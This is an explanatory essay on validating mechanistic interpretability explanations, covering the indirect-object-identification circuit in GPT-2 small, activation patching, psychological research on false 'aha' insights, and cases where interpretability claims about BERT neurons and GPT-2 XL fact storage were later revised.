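# Validating mechanistic interpretability explanations against false confidence

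## What is a mechanistic explanation, and when is it a false insight?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the parts and steps inside it. People design the training process of a language model, but nobody writes the procedure by which the trained model picks its next word. That procedure emerges from training as a very large set of numbers. Researchers can read each number exactly, repeat any run perfectly and change any value partway through a computation, but they still cannot explain how the model produces most of its behaviours. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field as a natural science whose objects are artificial and mathematical.

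Mechanistic explanations can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. An explanation may look right on the evidence its discoverers collected but later turn out to be incomplete, or to have little to do with what the network computes. Two explanations may also both appear valid yet contradict each other, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a published pair that does so for the same model. Describing exactly what has gone wrong in such cases requires some of the field's vocabulary and an example.

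### The parts of a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind the models in ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ ≈ 20.

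Between input and output the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

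$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have made their addition. Because the parts only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the encoded input plus everything the earlier parts have written. That is what makes it possible to ask what one part contributed.

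An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

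The vector that a part produces for a given input is its activation. Researchers would like to read activations one number (one "neuron") at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network supposedly represents, usually as directions in the space of possible activations. Two tools for finding features are common in the literature. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property chosen in advance off the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, which researchers then inspect and name. An SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that using one assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions.

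A circuit, finally, is a subset of the network's components and connections that, on the researcher's claim, carries out one behaviour.

### A worked example: who gets the drink?

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. Both figures compare only the two names. When the whole vocabulary is counted, the right name had an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*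 (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, apparently by a different measure.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. They attribute this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Position where they act | Role in the published circuit |
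|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John"; signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Previous Token Heads | "went", just after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto this position |
| Induction Heads | the second "John" | attend to "went"; supply the same repeat signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | the last token, "to" | attend to the second "John"; steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
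| Name Mover Heads | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | the last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | the last token | move the name when the regular Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, John.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers find a circuit like this by interfering with the network and watching the output. The simplest interference is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Wang and colleagues first overwrote activations with zeros and got noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. The team then switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated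 names. This preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about who is who.

Activation patching is more selective. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a near-copy with a different answer, in this case "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted sentence again but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If this shifts the model's prediction back towards "Mary", that activation carried relevant information.

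Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 on the clean run and −3 on the corrupted run, and that patching one head brings it to 1.2. The recovered share is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.2 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.2}{6} = 70\%$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. This formula is still standard. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, applies it only to pairs of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5. This precaution is sensible because, when the denominator is tiny, even a small change in the output becomes a large percentage.

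The shares of different heads need not add up to 100%, and the 70% does not mean that this head produces 70% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the stored activation of a late component already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Patching a late head may therefore restore the behaviour without revealing anything about the earlier heads whose outputs it uses. They also distinguish two kinds of patching, and a result from one does not imply a result from the other. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

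The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Swapping the second name, as above, leaves the setting and the pair of names unchanged. A component that registers only those has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model depends on it. Patching can also miss components that should respond. Using this corruption and a cut-off of two standard deviations, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads.

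### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the trouble with mechanistic explanations comes from presenting evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. For example, someone might make any of the following claims about head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the three Name Mover Heads.

1. The name "Mary" is present in the head's output.
2. The head's output affects the model's answer.
3. The head performs a particular step: it copies the name it attends to into the answer.
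4. Heads of this type are the only means, or the whole means, by which the model gets the name into the answer.

A successful probe supports only the claim that information is present in a network, which may well never use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore apply three criteria, borrowed from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), before they call an activation pattern a representation of some property. A probe must be able to read the property from the pattern. Removing the information must hurt the model's performance. It must also be possible to insert the pattern where it does not belong and make the model more likely to mistake its input for one that has the property.

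Ablation and patching test whether a component affects the output, but not why. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", an activation may carry the language of the sentence, the identity of the landmark and the fact that the question is about a location. Ablating it hurts the model's performance if the model needs any one of these. Components can also make the right answer less likely, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads might hedge the model's predictions, but call this speculation.

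Showing that a head performs a particular step requires testing that step. Wang and colleagues did this fairly thoroughly for the Name Mover Heads. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). The team then computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for some other heads is thinner. Wang and colleagues list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they skipped for lack of time. Recognising the Induction Heads' type did not settle what they were doing in this circuit. Earlier work had described such heads as continuing a repeated pattern, but here they supply information about position, by means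 that the team did not investigate.

The last claim is that an explanation describes the only mechanism, or all of it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, listed in the table as Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over. The team illustrates the general problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. A researcher who finds only one circuit can show that it performs the task perfectly but has still missed half of the mechanism.

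### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in this field by four conditions: it must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it. A chatbot combines a network with a method of picking tokens, and perhaps tools and stored prompts. The IOI circuit explains why the network produces the logits it does, but not what a product then does with them.

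An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an everyday counterexample: the pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each event leads to the next, but the aether does not exist. Attention heads easily meet this condition. Features are a harder case, and the same version acknowledges that it is not obvious what test would show that a feature is real.

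A causal-mechanistic explanation gives the chain from cause to effect without gaps. For a heated rod that expands, "the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them" describes a mechanism, while "metals expand when heated" cites a law. Correlations don't meet this condition, and neither do statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", or claims like "the model outputs 'Mary' because Mary is the indirect object".

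Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions, as the IOI circuit does. On the standard sentences, the rules "discard the name that occurs twice" and "pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause" give the same answers. They give different results when both names occur twice, for instance when an extra sentence about Mary's day stands between the trip to the store and the clause in which John hands over the drink. The subject rule still yields "Mary", but the repeat rule leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues ran such sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In control sentences where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is decent evidence that the model relies on spotting repeats. But when both names occurred twice, the model still preferred the right name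 more than three times out of four, even though the three-step procedure leaves no name to output. Something else contributes to the model's choice there, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. If someone assigned the copying step to the wrong heads, the explanation would still concern the model, refer to real components, give a causal chain and make predictions, though some of those predictions would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate term, explanatory faithfulness, for truth or closeness to it. They define it as the extent to which the intermediate values in the explanation match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. This is stricter than what most researchers mean by faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's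 behaviour under some test (formal versions of that test have their own problems).

### Illusion, false insight and justified explanation

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid on the available evidence but does not reflect the network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies, from 2021 and 2024, that found such explanations, some incomplete and the worst pure confabulation. An explanation can be an illusion in this sense whether or not anyone believes it.

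False insight is the feeling of sudden understanding attached to a wrong explanation. Psychologists have studied that feeling experimentally, but the definition requires only that having it doesn't guarantee the explanation is correct. A researcher may have the feeling about a correct circuit, or may accept an illusory one without it because a score was high.

An explanation is justified if its proponents have tested it against rival explanations of the same evidence and it has held up, though it can still turn out to be wrong. Justification applies only to the claim that was tested, so tests that justify "this head copies names" don't justify "these heads are the whole mechanism".

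Most explanations in this field are partly right, so calling one wrong requires specifying the scope in which it fails. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has a maxim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote and extend, that is roughly that people interpret a network only at a given scale of precision and by a given measure of precision. The scope also includes the inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result holds for the kind of prompts the researcher used and is not guaranteed to hold for others.

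The claim that Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit copy names is well supported for two-name sentences from 15 templates. On those sentences, the circuit alone reproduces 87% of the model's average logit difference, and whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. The circuit is not a complete account of how GPT-2 small does the task, and Wang and colleagues do not present it as one. They left the MLP layers out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found some where the gap was nearly as large as the original effect. Later analysts found that the set of heads one recovers depends on choices made during the analysis. None of this undermines the copying claim, so anyone who calls the circuit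 right or wrong needs to specify which of its claims and which sentences they mean.

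## Why does a wrong explanation feel like understanding?

People who solve a problem often say that the answer came suddenly, was pleasant, and felt right before anyone had checked it. Psychologists call this the aha experience. They mostly study it with puzzles, because puzzles have known answers, which let experimenters check whether a solution that feels right is correct.

### Strong feelings about wrong answers

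The Gestalt psychologists, who founded research on insight, thought that it consisted of seeing a problem in a new and better way. On that view an insight is always correct, and later experimenters usually discarded wrong answers without analysing them. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, analysed the wrong answers too. They showed 70 students short videos of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. When students had an idea, they stopped the video, rated from 0 to 100 whether it had come with an aha moment, and typed in their solution, without being told whether it was right.

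The students proposed 1,778 solutions, of which 654 were correct. Correct solutions had a higher average aha rating than wrong ones (66.5 against 52.3), but 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions (37%) were rated above the average for correct ones. Danek and Wiley do not report how many correct solutions were above that average. If about half were, or some 327, then a student with a strong aha feeling was more likely to be wrong than right, because there were many more wrong solutions than correct ones.

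Aha experiences also had similar components for correct and wrong solutions. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty predicted the aha rating in both cases. Relief helped to predict it only for correct solutions, and surprise only for wrong ones, but both effects were small. People therefore probably can't use relief or surprise to tell whether their own ideas are right.

### How to produce a false insight

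Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. Their 150 participants studied ten words on a theme, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then tried to solve four anagrams. One was misleading because its letters spelled "endanger", but the experimenters had arranged them to look like "gardener", which differs by a single letter. Participants had an aha moment for a wrong answer on 37% of the misleading trials, compared with 7% to 9% for the other anagrams.

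A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the themed list and the misleading arrangement of letters separately and together. Participants given both reported false insights on 24% of traps. The rate was 12% with the themed list and randomly scrambled letters, 7% with an unrelated list and the misleading letters, and 9% with neither. Only the combination made a clear difference, so people needed both an idea already in mind and something in front of them that resembled it.

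Participants rated the false insights slightly weaker on average than the correct ones. On a 10-point scale, the false insights averaged 5.81 and the correct ones 6.12 in the first experiment, and 5.43 and 6.06 in the second. Ratings varied between people by about two points, so a gap of half a point helps little in judging any one idea.

### Aha moments that rub off on other claims

An aha moment can also make an unrelated statement seem truer. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which people read a claim with a scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". They solve the anagram or see its solution, then rate how likely the claim is to be true. In a preregistered experiment with 300 participants, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020, *The dark side of Eureka*) found that people rated claims as truer when they had solved the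 anagram, even though solving it is no evidence for the claim and even when the claim was false. The effect was especially strong when they reported an aha moment (d = 0.629 standard deviations).

The same group then tested claims that are hard to check. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans and analysed data from 2,489 of the 3,000 participants. Participants who got anagrams saw, for example, "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to find "illusion" and then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). In the first sample, claims averaged 7.21 when people had an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The difference remained when the team looked only at anagrams solved correctly,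 so success at the puzzle can't fully explain it.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the experimenters could randomly assign anagrams but not aha moments, which participants reported after rating the claim. A claim that already seemed true may have made its missing word more satisfying to find. Laukkonen and colleagues argue against this, partly because the most and least believable claims produced aha moments at similar rates.

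Their next experiment is better evidence. They recruited 1,564 people and put a 10-second delay between the anagram and the claim for some of them. Without the delay, people rated claims almost a point truer when they had an aha moment (7.54 against 6.60). With the delay, the ratings were 6.20 and 6.02, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment is messier than its size suggests, because the analysis includes only 676 people, the group sizes listed in the article add up to 559, and the contrast between the delayed and undelayed groups was not significant among correctly solved anagrams.

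A ten-second pause may be enough to stop a feeling about an anagram from influencing a belief about free will. It is less obvious that a pause would help a scientist, whose aha moment is about the hypothesis itself and returns whenever they think about it.

### The eureka heuristic

A common explanation for why people rely on a feeling that can so easily mislead them is the eureka heuristic, a mental shortcut for deciding which new ideas to trust. People can't observe most of the thinking that produces an idea, so they have no record of the steps to review. But they can feel how well it fits with what they already know. When that feeling is strong, they can pick out the idea and act on it without a slow check.

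On this account, the feeling is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Grimmer and colleagues interpret their anagram results this way. The list of gardening words had changed what was on participants' minds, and "gardener" fit with that, even though it was the wrong answer.

The shortcut seems to work most of the time. McGuinness and colleagues note that across magic tricks, anagrams, rebus puzzles, ambiguous pictures and word associations, solutions with an aha moment are more likely to be correct than solutions without one. In an experiment that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, people squeezed a device during their aha moments, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right. In PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity*, Laukkonen advises people to trust their insights on average but remember that they are fallible.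 That is sensible for easy puzzles, where most solutions are right anyway.

More recent work treats the aha rating as a judgement people infer from various cues, whereas earlier psychologists often took it as a direct readout of how someone reached a solution. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested the older view on 377 students with four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them. Students reported the first move that came to mind, then their solution, and then how much it had felt like an aha moment. If the feeling marks a change in how a person sees the problem, it should be strongest for people who start out wrong and end up right, but it was strongest for people whose first move was already correct. On two of the puzzles, students who recovered from a wrong start gave no higher aha ratings than students who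 got the puzzle wrong.

Wiley and Miller suggest that people were responding to how quickly the solution came and how pleasant it was to have one. They acknowledge that some students may have changed their view of the problem before they reported a first move, but their reading fits a wider argument in memory research. In *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, Schwartz and Cleary (2025) argue that the process that produces an experience can differ from the process that produces the performance. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, one process has failed to retrieve it, and another creates the feeling of being close, partly from how familiar the question is. If aha moments work the same way, a person can fully feel that they have solved a problem when the process that was supposed to solve it has failed.

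One likely cue is a sudden drop in how hard the problem seems. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024), 160 people rated the difficulty of rebus puzzles after five seconds and again after solving them. One such puzzle was the word "knowledge" with a gap in the middle, for "a gap in one's knowledge". Among correct solutions, the stronger the aha moment, the more the difficulty rating fell.

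### Holding on to a wrong answer

In the same experiment, participants entered an answer, then saw the correct one and had to say whether theirs matched. In 269 trials, they said a wrong answer matched. Their aha ratings for these answers averaged 3.29 out of 7, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers they admitted were wrong. Correct answers averaged 3.67, so the wrong answers that participants said matched had felt almost as good as correct ones.

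This was an additional analysis, and Moroshkina and colleagues can't tell whether participants missed the difference or thought their own answer was better. Some of the answers may also have been nearly right, which could explain both the stronger feeling and the mistake. Still, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with magic tricks. Participants proposed a solution and then chose from four options, only one of which was correct. After a false insight, they tended to pick the option closest to their wrong idea, but after a wrong idea without an aha moment, they were as likely to change their answer as to repeat it.

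### What an aha moment is worth as evidence

How much an aha moment should change someone's mind depends on how likely the idea was to be right in the first place. Suppose that one in ten of a researcher's hypotheses is right, so that the odds are 1 to 9, and that an aha moment is three times as likely for a right hypothesis as for a wrong one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{aha})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{aha})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{aha}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{aha}\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{1}{9}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}$$

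If 10 out of 100 hypotheses are right, and a researcher has an aha moment for 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 6 right hypotheses and 18 wrong ones will feel like discoveries. A hypothesis that feels like a discovery therefore has a 25% chance of being right, up from 10% before the aha moment. This increase is useful for deciding what to test next, but three out of four of these hypotheses are still wrong.

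All these numbers are invented, and a ratio of three may be too high. In the magic trick data, the ratio is about 1.35 (50% divided by 37%), assuming half of the correct solutions were above their own average. Danek and Wiley also describe an early study by Metcalfe in which solvers repeatedly rated how close they felt to a solution. The ratings jumped suddenly before 76% of correct solutions and 52% of incorrect ones, a ratio of about 1.5. If the starting odds are 1 to 9, ratios like these give a probability of only 13% or 14% that an idea is right. If half of someone's ideas are right at the start, a ratio of three gives 75%. The same feeling can therefore be a much better guide to easy puzzles than to hard ones.

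Right ideas tend to come with an aha moment, and it is easy to conclude wrongly that ideas that come with an aha moment tend to be right. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* proposes that this kind of mistake explains a memory illusion. People may believe that they remember things better when they found them with an aha moment, so when a word gives them one, they may conclude that they must have seen the word before.

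The calculation also doesn't mean that the researcher should ignore the hypothesis. To raise its odds of being right from 1:3 to 9:1, they would need a test that right hypotheses pass 27 times as often as wrong ones. A second aha moment would not be enough, even from a colleague, if both people were looking at the same examples.

### Thinking that one could explain it

An aha moment passes quickly, but people's lasting sense of understanding can also be wrong. *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) called one version of this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and many people had thought they had an explanation until they tried to give it.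 The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, so the effect was not just general overconfidence.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons why people are especially likely to overestimate their grasp of explanations. When people can see the parts of a device, they mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they already know. They may also know what a part is for and assume they know how it works. Explanations also have no obvious end, so it is hard to notice that one is incomplete. All of this could apply to a circuit diagram. For example, a reader who sees a box labeled "S-Inhibition Heads" learns what the heads do and may think they also know how the heads do it.

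Philosophers of science disagree about whether the sense of understanding is evidence of a good explanation. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this sense often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning a result, that one would have predicted it. He concludes that the feeling is no sign of a good explanation, and that what matters is accuracy.

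De Regt (2004), in *Making Sense of Understanding*, accepts that the feeling is a poor guide but thinks Trout rejects too much along with it. For de Regt, understanding is a skill. Scientists understand a theory when they can use it, for instance to construct explanations and to see roughly what will happen in a new case. Grimm (2009), in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*, partly defends the feeling, arguing that it can be fairly reliable when a person's background beliefs are sound.

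The experiments seem to support a position between Trout and Grimm. The feeling carries some information, but Grimm's condition is demanding. The participants who saw "gardener" had sound beliefs about English, yet ten words on a list misled them. De Regt's version is the most useful in practice because someone else can check a skill. If a person claims to understand a circuit, a colleague can give them a new sentence and ask them to predict what the network will do.

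In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) focuses on what people do once they feel they understand something. People have limited time, so they need a signal that they have thought enough about a question, and they often use a sense of clarity. An explanation that feels clear therefore tends to end the search for a better one. Nguyen is mainly concerned with systems that exploit this, such as conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics. The same thing can happen in a laboratory without any intent to deceive, when a researcher skips the remaining tests because the explanation already seems clear.

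### From puzzles to neural networks

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make a related argument that the field had relied too heavily on intuition, and that this had in some cases produced an illusion of progress. One of their case studies is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Another is research on single neurons that respond mostly to one kind of thing, such as pictures of cats. Experiments that removed such neurons, or trained networks to have fewer of them, gave little support to the idea that they are especially important, even though it is natural to assume that a network uses its cat neurons to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn their intuitions into specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute, rather than abandon them.

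The field has changed since 2020, and researchers who claim to have found a circuit now usually also report ablations or patching. But they still rely heavily on intuition before that stage, when they decide what a component is for. Several features of interpretability work probably make an aha moment less informative than it is when solving a puzzle.

Researchers often name a feature from a sparse autoencoder by reading the texts on which it is most active. Suppose the top twenty are all about gardening. "This is a gardening feature" will come to mind at once, and each further text will seem to confirm it. But the list leaves out the texts on which the feature is moderately active, which may have nothing to do with gardens, and any texts about gardening on which it is inactive. A wrong label can therefore fit the list as well as a right one, and if it does, the ratio in Bayes' rule falls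 towards one. This resembles the anagram trap, in which a themed list was followed by something that looked like a match.

There are also many stories to choose from. In the example above, a wrong hypothesis had a 20% chance of producing an aha moment. If a researcher considers 20 wrong stories about the same component, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them feels like a discovery is

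$$1-0.8^{20}\approx 99\%$$

A researcher who keeps trying ideas until one feels right will almost always find one that does, and readers of the resulting paper will usually see only that idea.

Another difficulty is that people describe features using human concepts, which the features may not match. If the eureka heuristic is right, an idea feels true when it fits what a person already knows. That knowledge is relevant to a question about English words or stage magic, but a network may use some combination of spelling, position and grammar that no language has a word for. The closest human concept could then feel exactly right because it is familiar, but familiarity is not evidence that the network uses it.

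Feedback is also harder to get for explanations of a trained language model, because there is no known solution to check them against. A decisive experiment may take weeks, and for some claims it may not exist yet. Even when an experimenter can show people the solution to a puzzle a few seconds later, some of them still insist that they were right.

The best evidence on what happens without quick feedback comes from working professionals. McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed diaries in which 53 writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants noted whether each idea had come with an aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7, then rated the same ideas again six months later.

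| Ideas | Average rating on the day | Average rating after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha moment | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without one | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha moment | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without one | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Writers' aha ideas lost much of their advantage, while physicists' aha ideas held up. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because physicists mostly work on problems with one right answer, and writers on problems with many acceptable ones. They call the writers' early overestimate the "aha glow". They also compared the two kinds of problem directly in an online study of 100 people. When participants came up with creative uses for everyday objects, the strength of an insight predicted their ratings of their own ideas far better than it predicted independent judges' ratings.

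Interpretability researchers are like the physicists in that there is a fact about what a network computes. But choosing a label for a feature is an open-ended task with many acceptable-looking answers, which is closer to the writers' situation. The comparison with the physicists is also limited because they rated how creative their ideas were, not whether they were true.

Some researchers have measured how people respond to interpretability tools, though not to mechanistic explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the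 illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. They showed explanations of individual predictions to 40 people in a supervised study and 107 online. Participants formed a picture of how the whole model worked, but became less confident in it once the experimenters tested their understanding.

There appears to be no published study of aha moments, or of confidence before and after testing, among people who do mechanistic interpretability. Applying the findings on anagrams to circuits is therefore an inference, and the size of the effect could be quite different. Interpretability researchers have expertise that students working out a magic trick lack, and they can spend months on an idea that a puzzle solver has to judge in seconds. They also choose harder problems and have a career interest in the answer. An experimenter could test the effect in researchers directly,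 without much difficulty, by giving them networks with a built-in mechanism, recording how sure they were when an explanation came to them, and checking whether the explanation matched the mechanism.

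## Which accepted explanations were later overturned or cut back?

Interpretability researchers have several times withdrawn or narrowed an explanation that looked well supported. Four cases are documented well enough to trace from the first observation to the revision. They concern a single neuron, the storage of facts, learning from examples in a prompt, and a network that plays a board game. Nobody recorded how sure the researchers felt, so the cases are evidence about illusions rather than aha moments. We know about them only because someone rechecked the explanations, so we can't use them to estimate how many unchecked explanations are wrong.

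### A neuron with several meanings

BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers mostly use to turn sentences into vectors, not to write text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether single neurons in BERT's last layer stand for something people can name. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones on which a neuron was most active. For neuron 221, these included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears.

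Researchers commonly inferred a neuron's meaning from the examples that activated it most, and this had worked well for image networks. The questions were also about the same subject and phrased similarly, so it was natural to conclude that neuron 221 detects song titles.

The team then gave the same model sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences for neuron 221 opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

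Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for 25 neurons | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for 33 random directions | 82% | 18% |
| 29 random draws | 14% | 38% |

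Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The random directions are the more troubling result. Nobody had any reason to think that BERT uses them, yet their top examples were as easy to label as those of real neurons. (Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry, since they can yield readable features even from networks with random weights.)

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences sit close together, so the neighbours of the sentence farthest along any direction tend to lie nearly as far along it. The top ten can therefore share a topic even if the direction has no meaning of its own. The four collections also occupy separate regions, so a new collection puts a different cluster of sentences at the far end. Annotators added to the problem by seeing patterns that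 others did not. The most generous recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how active a neuron was, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time, in 2 of the 120 possible orderings. Within a single collection of text, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, but chance alone would produce that for about one pair in 13 million if the collections were independent. The study still overturned the song label for neuron 221 and the assumption that the top examples from one body of text are enough to name a neuron.

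### Where a model stores a fact

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where such a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same sentence, with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle".

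Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network work like a lookup table that takes in a representation of the subject and returns facts about it.

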